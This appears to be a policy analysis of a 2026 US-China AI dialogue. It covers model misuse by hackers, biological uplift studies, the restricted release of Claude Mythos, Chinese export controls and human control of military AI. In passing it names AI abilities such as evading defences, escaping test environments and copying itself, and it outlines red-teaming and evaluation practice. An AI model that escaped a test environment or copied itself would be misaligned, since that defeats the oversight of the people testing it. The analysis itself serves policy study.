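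Al-Sayed concludes that a channel modelled on the nuclear centers is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them to account. Governments that sent notices through the nuclear centers knew about the missiles because they owned them. Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak in both countries but would start on the channel anyway, since building one takes time and the risks are growing quickly. Their argument on timing is stronger, because even an imperfect channel would have carried some true warnings this year. But they do not discuss how opening the channel would change the meaning of silence, which means little now because nobody expects a call but will start to look like evidence that nothing has gone wrong once both governments have promised to warn each other.

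The two governments could reduce that danger by letting the channel carry questions as well as warnings. If Beijing could ask whether certain internet addresses belonged to an American AI company, Washington would learn of the incident even if the company had never reported it. Washington could reply within the hour that it did not know and was finding out. A guilty government could send the same reply, so the reply alone would not clear the American government. But the exchange would give American officials a reason to call the company.

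## Keeping advanced models from non-state actors

A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a terrorist organisation, a criminal gang or a lone hacker. When Bessent described the dialogue in May 2026, the first purpose he gave was to keep advanced models from non-state actors. Geopolitechs reports that a Treasury official had already named this threat on 24 April as a subject for the Beijing summit.

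Keeping advanced models from non-state actors looks like the easiest interest for the two countries to share. Neither government gains if a gang can shut down hospitals, and they can discuss the problem without discussing their own armed forces. Each also depends on the other's controls. Geopolitechs argues that if the United States restricted access to its most dangerous models and China did not, criminals could get the same capabilities from China. The same problem would arise if only China restricted access.

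Bessent made the aim sound less neutral. He told CNBC that the talks would not be happening if China were ahead, and that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and spread them around the world, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models, Bessent says*. Chinese officials could reasonably see that as a plan to set AI rules for everyone.

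It can also be hard to say who is a non-state actor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacking group, probably based in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates. The group gathered material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, and one student was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. But all of its hands-on break-ins targeted victims in China. Beijing might regard these students as criminals, recruits or both. If an agreement did not settle such cases, either government could protect useful hackers by denying any connection with them.

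### Three ways to get hold of a model

A non-state actor can steal a model's parameters, download an open-weight model or misuse a public service. Each needs a different remedy:

| Route | What the actor gets | Who can prevent it | What anyone can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the parameters | A full copy | The developer, through good security | Very little |
| Downloading an open-weight model | A full copy, legally | The developer, before publication | Very little |
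| Misusing a public service | The model's help for as long as the account lasts | The company running the service | Close the account |

The documented cases mostly involve public services. Some criminals pay for an account and disguise what they are doing, while others steal another customer's access. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says all of these attempts to reach the model failed.

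Closing an account is effective only if the user can't get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also found a platform, used by virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve, that sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests Claude would refuse. Similarly, if only one country had strict safeguards, users could turn to models from another.

### What AI adds to cyberattacks

In September 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to automate an estimated 80 to 90% of a spying operation against about thirty targets, according to The Debrief's *Anthropic’s First Autonomous AI Hack Claim Exposes the New Front*. Within a year, Anthropic was finding the same method among every type of attacker it investigated. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions, from a platform that manages election campaigns.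 A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group, went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. None of these attackers had a model as capable as Mythos.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that how well they organised the AI's work mattered more.

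This is good evidence that AI lets small groups work faster and attempt more, but weaker evidence of how much additional damage they do. Anthropic sees only its own customers, and it chose its most notable cases. ShinyHunters was also stealing data on a large scale before it used AI. In mid-September, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) noted that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but that nobody had yet seen a proportionate rise in attacks.

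### What AI adds to biological weapons work

Researchers use "uplift" for the ability a person gains from AI beyond what the internet alone provides. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half could also use the leading models of summer 2025, with some safety filters switched off.

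Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, however. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

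Results on computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Knowing the right answer evidently does not give a beginner the manual skill for lab work or the experience to notice that a culture is dying.

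That is somewhat reassuring about 2025, but less so about today. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA, so automation may replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some training may gain more than beginners because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but it says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

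Anthropic has published five cases of worrying biological work. All involved practising scientists, several of them with state support, and none involved a terrorist group. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The case for acting on biology therefore rests more on how bad an attack could be and how fast the models are improving than on anything a non-state actor is known to have done with AI.

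### How Mythos affected the talks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because hackers could have used its ability to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a restricted release in which eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, got early access to repair important software. More than 40 other organisations joined them. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws. None of the named partners was a Chinese company. Anthropic also refused to give a Chinese think tank access, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor.

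Officials in Washington feared that criminals or terrorists could use such a model to disrupt the financial system. Bessent's Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software, which may help explain his strong interest in the subject.

The administration also worried about China. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until it settled the matter with the government. According to a single unnamed source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), one reason for the order was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it gained access, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject when they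 discussed the order. A Trump adviser publicly gave a different reason, that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that Chinese officials feared the United States could use Mythos as a weapon against China, and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Mythos in an official journal as a sign of growing danger to China's critical infrastructure. Martin reports that Chen did not claim anyone had used it against China.

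Mythos gave the two governments a reason to talk, but its restricted release also created a new grievance for China. A restricted release protects the defenders the company selects, and Anthropic had selected none that China could rely on.

It also protects them only temporarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the spring that Chinese models might be six to twelve months behind Mythos, according to Geopolitechs. If he was right, a Chinese equivalent should appear between October 2026 and the spring of 2027. Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos* reports that in May the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency warned lawmakers that Chinese companies, unlike Anthropic, might not offer trusted defenders early access.

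### The dispute over open release

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Those users can train the safeguards out of their copies, and the developer cannot stop them by closing their accounts.

A large model's size gives a little protection, though a criminal gang could rent the hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has at least two trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would need about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has.

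Washington is concerned about commercial competition from Chinese models as well as their use by criminals. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* describes American worries about Chinese open-weight models that are nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the price. US agencies also say that Chinese companies built their models partly by distillation. Chinese officials could therefore suspect that an American proposal to restrict open models on safety grounds was meant to protect American sales.

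There are good arguments for open release. A business can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep its data there and adapt the model to its work (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Poorer countries get advanced technology cheaply, and Chen has called AI an "international public good". Countries that use open models also don't depend on a foreign company's choice of partners. In May, Germany's cybersecurity agency had to rely on Britain and the United States for information about Mythos because neither the EU nor its member states had been able to test it. American developers, including OpenAI, also release some open models.

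These arguments are convincing for most models but much weaker for one that can find and exploit flaws as well as Mythos can, because attackers would get it on the same day as defenders, and flaws take time to fix. The fixes for the PHP flaws came out more than two months after researchers built working attacks.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The commerce ministry said it wanted to stop "non-state actors or malicious entities" from misusing AI against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This stated aim is very close to what Bessent said in May.

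A model counts as frontier under the draft if it meets any one of three tests. Its training took at least 10^26 calculations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model met the first test, since the largest had used about a fifth of that computing. Four met the second. The draft would treat a developer's actions as follows:

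| What a Chinese developer wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Send AI with powerful hacking abilities abroad | Banned |
| Transfer a frontier model's weights to a foreign company | Needs a licence |
| Publish the weights of a new frontier model | Gets an "automatic licence" |
| Keep offering weights that are already public | Exempt |
| Let foreigners use a model through an app or website | Exempt |

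The exemption for published technology is sensible, because a ban could not undo the release of Kimi K3. But ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules take effect. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville expects the automatic licences to let Beijing monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, though officials could later use the licences to delay or block a release.

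The ban in the first row may matter most to the dialogue. It covers AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Because this AI is in the prohibited category, it could not get the automatic licences available for restricted technology. If publishing weights counts as an export, the draft would stop a Chinese company from publishing a new model with those abilities. The ministries have not made clear whether it does, and public comments on the draft closed only on 15 November. Still, the Chinese government has proposed in writing that some AI is too dangerous to send abroad, and danger was also Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos.

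### What the two governments could agree on

Even if the two governments disagreed about open release in general, each could promise to have its own testers check new models for a short list of dangerous abilities before anyone published the weights, and to hold back any model above a set level. In unofficial talks, American experts have suggested joint work on testing and biosecurity. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint tests would become a way to spy on Chinese companies, so it would be easier for each country to test its own models.

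The level would have to be fixed rather than set relative to existing models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the American developer Reflection, describes a trial of whether its model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3 in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. This comparison makes sense for one company, since withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is already public. But it is a poor rule for all developers, because small increases compound. If each new open model gave 10% more help than the last, and each developer considered that acceptable, the help would grow about 2.6-fold after ten releases without any single release looking reckless. A comparison with what a novice can do using only the internet would avoid this drift.

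The governments could also agree to give defenders a head start. The Business Times reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has proposed releasing models in tiers according to their risks. Project Glasswing already works a little like this. Washington is unlikely to let Chinese companies use Mythos, but American companies could use it to repair open-source software that both countries rely on. Such repairs were one of the few topics on which Kimmel's veteran officials were hopeful. Chinese companies could do the same with their own models. The repairs would address part of Beijing's complaint without giving it access to Mythos.

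Some safeguards work without controlling models. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, whether the customer used Claude, Kimi or a textbook. Companies that rent out computing power can look for customers using it to attack others. The two governments could require both checks at home and compare what they learn about criminals.

Preventing theft is a less promising subject, even though it fits Bessent's words best. Each government suspects the other's spies of wanting its companies' models, so neither will explain in detail how those companies guard them.

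A promise to test models before publication would be easier to check for China's open models than for America's closed ones. Once a Chinese company publishes a model, American testers can download it and see whether it exceeds the agreed level. Chinese testers could not do the same with a model that Anthropic keeps on its own servers, so Beijing would probably ask for something in return. By the time American testers found a violation, criminals could already have downloaded the model.

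## Human control of military decisions

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about their own armed forces' use of AI. According to The Straits Times, he said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

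China's account does not mention military decisions. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This was Xi's recommendation, and in this account the two sides "agreed" only to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Xinhua's longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it does not mention military decisions either. Xi had used almost the same words about human control at the White House in September, as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* shows, so they are not evidence of a new agreement in Shenzhen.

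VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement. Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum limits on super intelligence would be good, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

Xi may have agreed to the military point in conversation but preferred not to publish it. Or he may have repeated his general position on human control, and the Americans may have assumed it covered the armed forces. Trump similarly took Xi's politeness about the name "super intelligence" for consent. The second explanation seems a little more likely, because Beijing was willing to publish a similar promise in 2024. Unless China confirms the military point, it is safest to treat it as the American account of a conversation.

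### The Lima understanding

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

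| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" that SI makes, or only "major" actions |
| The human's part | Control | Involvement |
| Form | A sentence in each government's written account | Remarks by Bessent on television |
| Chinese confirmation | Yes | No |

The new statement is broader than the Lima promise because it covers conventional weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the Lima promise did not require the United States to change anything because it already had a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. A rule about all major operations could affect what both militaries buy and how they train.

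The new statement is weaker in every other respect. It has no text, and China has not confirmed it. It requires humans to be "involved" in decisions rather than to control them, and an officer could meet that requirement by watching a screen. The word "major" also exempts an undefined set of lesser decisions, whereas the category of nuclear weapons is clear.

A nuclear strike is a major military action, so both the Lima and Shenzhen understandings cover it. If officials came to treat Shenzhen as a replacement for Lima, the commitment on nuclear strikes would be weaker, because a human would only have to be involved in a decision that Biden and Xi said humans must control.

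Both understandings also leave open the possibility that a president makes the final decision personally but relies on AI to warn of incoming enemy missiles. If the warning is false, control of the final decision may not help much.

### Degrees of human control

People who agree that a human should be involved can have very different arrangements in mind. The strictest is approval, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". The system may find a target and recommend an attack, but it can't attack until a person agrees to that particular attack. Under supervision, with a human "on the loop", the system attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The loosest is advance tasking, in which a person decides beforehand what the system may attack, where and for how long, and nobody has to approve or watch the attacks after that.

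An automatic gun guarding the gate of a base could be under three kinds of human control. With approval, a guard presses a button before each shot. With supervision, the gun fires at intruders by itself unless the guard stops it. With advance tasking, the guard sets the boundary and the hours, switches the gun on and leaves it unattended.

The Pentagon's main policy on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input. The directive classifies an autonomous weapon as "operator-supervised" if the operator can step in and stop it.

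Other countries do not necessarily use these categories. International talks have produced no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Tan (2026) calls this a critical gap in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. American and Chinese officials could both promise never to give up human control but mean different arrangements by it.

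The degree of control is also not a complete guide to safety. A supervisor with two seconds to stop an attack on a crowded street may have less real control than an officer who fires an unrecallable missile at a radar in an empty desert, because the officer knows fairly well what the missile will hit.

### What a major military action might be

Two of Bessent's three statements depend on the word "major", which he did not define. A definition based on the size of the force would be the easiest to apply. For example, negotiators could classify any operation with more than a hundred weapons as major, but a single missile fired at an aircraft carrier would then be minor.

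They could use the expected number of deaths instead. This is closer to what people worry about, but a commander has to estimate the deaths in advance, perhaps with the same software that recommended the attack. This measure also misses some of the most dangerous events. If an American drone sank an empty Chinese patrol boat, nobody would die, but the attack might still start a war.

For these two countries, the risk of war between them matters most. A workable definition might therefore include any use of nuclear weapons, any attack on the other country's forces or territory, and any other attack likely to kill more than an agreed number of people. Officers could apply the first two conditions without predicting deaths. The two sides would still have to decide whether a cyberattack that shuts down a port counts, and whether to judge many small strikes separately or together.

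### Missile defence

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 27 kilometres away, flying just above the sea at 900 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 30 seconds. If a sailor needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot, the ship can respond to three missiles. If eight arrive together, five get through because no one has time to approve shots at them.

Navies let defensive systems fire automatically while the crew supervises, because some attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Directive 3000.09 requires a special senior review for most autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles from such attacks.

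A ban on all such systems would leave crews defenceless, and neither government is likely to want one. But the systems can hit the wrong targets. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. If the aircraft had been Chinese, Beijing would have treated the incident as serious. An exception for missile defence makes sense if it has conditions, such as requiring a person to decide when to switch on the automatic mode and to keep it off when friendly or civilian aircraft are near.

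### A drone swarm

Suppose a commander sends 200 drones into a valley with orders to destroy every air defence radar they find there in the next two hours. The commander approves the operation once, and the drones then choose the targets, divide them among themselves and attack without further approval.

The commander has been involved in launching the operation, but the drones are acting autonomously in what looks like a major military action, so the attack fits one of Bessent's statements and conflicts with another. The Czech news site Centrum.cz asked whether approval of a whole operation is enough or a commander has to confirm each strike. The American government has not answered that question.

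A commander's approval of a drone attack becomes a weaker form of control as time passes, because conditions at the target can change. An hour after launch, medics may have parked ambulances beside a targeted radar, and the commander never considered whether to attack it with them there. A shorter mission, a smaller area and a narrower list of targets would keep the attack closer to what the commander approved. The ability to recall the drones would also help, but an enemy can jam their radio links, and armed forces want autonomous drones partly because these can operate without a link.

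### A commander who always agrees

In the last case, a human approves every attack. Suppose an officer receives 300 recommended targets during a ten-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each, and 15 of them are wrong. If the officer approves all 300, the armed forces make the same 15 mistakes they would have made without a human reviewer.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he supports the aim of the presidents' understanding. But he thinks that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He expects fatal mistakes to happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

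The Patriot accidents support his view. An American review published in 2005 found that the batteries' procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained the crews to trust the software. The crews were present, but they had little time or reason to disagree with the software.

Human approval can still be worth having under pressure, because it identifies someone who is answerable for an attack and gives that person the chance to refuse. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that this was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with more than five missiles. Petrov had an independent reason to doubt the computers, which the officer with 300 targets lacks.

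Armed forces can also test whether officers really check the recommendations they approve, by mixing deliberately false ones into exercises and counting how many each officer catches. An officer who catches 60% would, at that rate, reduce the 15 mistakes in the example above to 6. An officer who catches none needs more time, better information or fewer targets to check. Cutting the decisions in a shift from 300 to 30 would allow 20 minutes for each.

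Liao's objection is therefore strongest for routine targeting in a fast war. It is weaker for the decision to start a war, which leaders usually have time to discuss. The table applies Bessent's three statements to the three cases.

| Case | Humans "always" involved in military decisions | No autonomy in "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
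| Automatic missile defence | Met, if supervision counts as involvement | Met, if shooting down missiles is not major | Met, if a person switched the system on |
| Swarm with one approval | Met, if one approval is enough | Probably broken | Met |
| Commander who accepts every recommendation | Met | Met on paper | Met |

The commander passes every test, even though the machine has in effect made all the decisions. A more useful rule would specify how much time and independent information a commander must have.

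### American policy and plans

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The department issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023.

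Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update it and told him to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. The memorandum also directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster while keeping their systems "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

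A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision of the directive on autonomous weapons could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He also feared that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, so that the country would expel those forces. He noted that the existing directive requires autonomous weapons to work as intended, stay within a defined area, allow people to stop them and resist tampering. These requirements are more specific than anything Bessent reported from Shenzhen, and negotiators could borrow several of them.

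The Pentagon has also changed its guidance on how to choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports, citing Bloomberg News, that in April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine that foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas but leaves the ethical guidelines for later.

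A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not choose or strike targets on its own, and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This reply is about current practice, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future. But the Pentagon can decide which decisions count as "critical", so the word has the same weakness as Bessent's "major".

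The Pentagon does not always follow its existing guidance on AI closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But keeping a promise of human supervision requires people who can tell when a system has become unreliable, and the Pentagon seems to be short of them.

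The Pentagon plans to expand its use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to provide drones and robotic systems across the armed forces. A four-star officer would lead it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Part of the reason is the war in Ukraine, where drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties.

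The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Hegseth's target date is 1 October 2027, and Congress still has to approve the plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Until then, Project Agincourt will prepare the way by bringing military operators together with entrepreneurs, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Each branch of the armed forces will also set up its own part of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The work has continued since Shenzhen. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo from the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines exactly two months after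 Hegseth's announcement.

None of this violates the understanding that Bessent described, because a command can buy thousands of autonomous drones and still have a person launch every operation. But if one approval at the start of an operation were enough to comply, the understanding would do little to restrain the Pentagon.

### Chinese policy and plans

China has published much less about how its forces may use autonomous weapons, and its clearest statements come from diplomacy. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on conventional weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that are lethal, work without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that can exceed human expectations. In the same paper, China accepted other highly autonomous weapons as long as they were always under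 human control, including the ability to suspend them at any time.

If Xi meant the same thing by "human control" in Shenzhen, he would accept a weapon that picks its own targets as long as someone could stop it. Such supervision is a weaker requirement than having a person approve each attack.

Beijing's plans are harder to judge from outside. At a military parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots, but the parade revealed little about whether humans would choose their targets. Liao told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. American planners give the same reason for their interest in autonomy, so each side's plans help justify the other's.

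A promise that a person can always stop a weapon would be closer to both countries' published policies than a promise that a person will approve every attack. It would allow automatic missile defence, but it would rule out the swarm in the valley if the drones kept attacking after losing their radio link. The two militaries would probably resist that restriction most.

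## What joint guardrails could mean

On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters at the White House that super intelligence might be "too super". He said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. China's account of the meeting describes no agreed safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

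In AI policy, a guardrail is anything that keeps an AI system or its developer within safe bounds, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, or a law that stops a company from releasing the chatbot. Between two governments, "joint guardrails" could mean at least four things. They could exchange methods for testing models before release, with neither side required to use them. They could adopt parallel national rules, so that American and Chinese companies faced similar requirements at home. They could make promises to each other, with no inspections. Or they could accept limits that each side can check, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. The table lists these from least to most demanding.

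| Meaning | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it | No public commitment |
| Parallel national rules | Relies mostly on voluntary measures at home | Has binding rules at home and wants shared international ones |
| Declared promises | Made one on nuclear weapons in 2024 and reported one on military decisions in 2026 | Made the nuclear promise but has not confirmed the military one |
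| Limits that each side can check | Has proposed none and refuses to slow down | Has proposed none and refuses to slow down |

Trump's announcement seems to contradict what he had told APEC leaders in Shenzhen the day before. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", though he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). He could still make a deal with Xi, since an agreement between two countries is not global regulation. But a cap on computing power would "control" the technology, so if Trump meant what he said at APEC, only the milder guardrails are open to him.

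In November 2025 Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation that could set shared governance rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026 he called for such rules and for shared technical standards. But he has not offered to slow down China's own companies.

Neither government supported a slowdown when it had the chance in September. On the 12th, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The same day, Trump called AI taking over the world a "hoax" (Mint, *AI development pace debate grows*). Trump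 has since become a little more worried, but Beijing has shown no sign of a similar change. On 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026).

### Exchanging test methods

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described on 10 November is still only an American expectation. But before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China. Testing a model before release would fit that description.

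To test a model for a dangerous ability, testers first choose the danger, such as attacks on computer networks. They write tasks that the model can complete only if it has the relevant skill. Then they try to get the model to perform as well as it can, because a determined criminal would do the same. They compare the score with a level they set in advance, above which the company should add safeguards or withhold the model. Many companies also use red teams, which act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

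Some of this would be much more useful to a rival than the rest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways cooperation could backfire. It could speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

Techniques for getting the best out of a model are especially sensitive. Researchers found some years ago that models did much better on many tasks if told to "think step by step". Testers used the phrase to find out what a model could do at its best, and developers then built it into the standing instructions of some of their products. A Chinese company that learned an equally effective technique from American testers could use it to improve its own models almost immediately.

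The test questions can also reveal dangerous information. A realistic test of whether a model could attack a power grid may describe the weak points of a real grid. A good biology test shows which steps experts consider hardest, and someone who wants to build a dangerous model can use its score to measure their progress. A company that has the questions can also train its model on them, after which the score means little.

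The table sorts the main things one side could hand over. The ratings broadly follow the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues.

| What one side would hand over | What a rival could gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A list of dangers to test for | A sense of what worries the other side | Low |
| General software for running tests | Little, since Britain already publishes its own | Low |
| Statistical methods for making tests reliable | Better tests | Low |
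| Questions that check for false or biased answers | Little of military value | Low |
| Questions about cyberattacks or weapons | Expert knowledge, and a score to aim at | High |
| Techniques for getting a model's best performance | Stronger models | High |
| Access to an unreleased model | A chance to copy or tamper with it | High |

The low-risk items are more useful than they look. Suppose a model succeeds in only one out of ten attempts to break into a certain kind of server. Testers who try once have a 90% chance of seeing it fail and calling it safe. The chance that it fails every time drops to about 12% with 20 tries and about 4% with 30. An American tester could explain this to a Chinese one without revealing anything about servers. If both countries then agreed to run every task at least 30 times, each would have a better idea of what the other meant by "we tested it and found nothing".

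Helping a rival with safety has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Washington was better off if Soviet weapons had good locks, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without describing the bombs. A method for testing AI models is a good candidate for sharing if the country that shares it is better off when its rival uses it, and can explain it without describing its own models.

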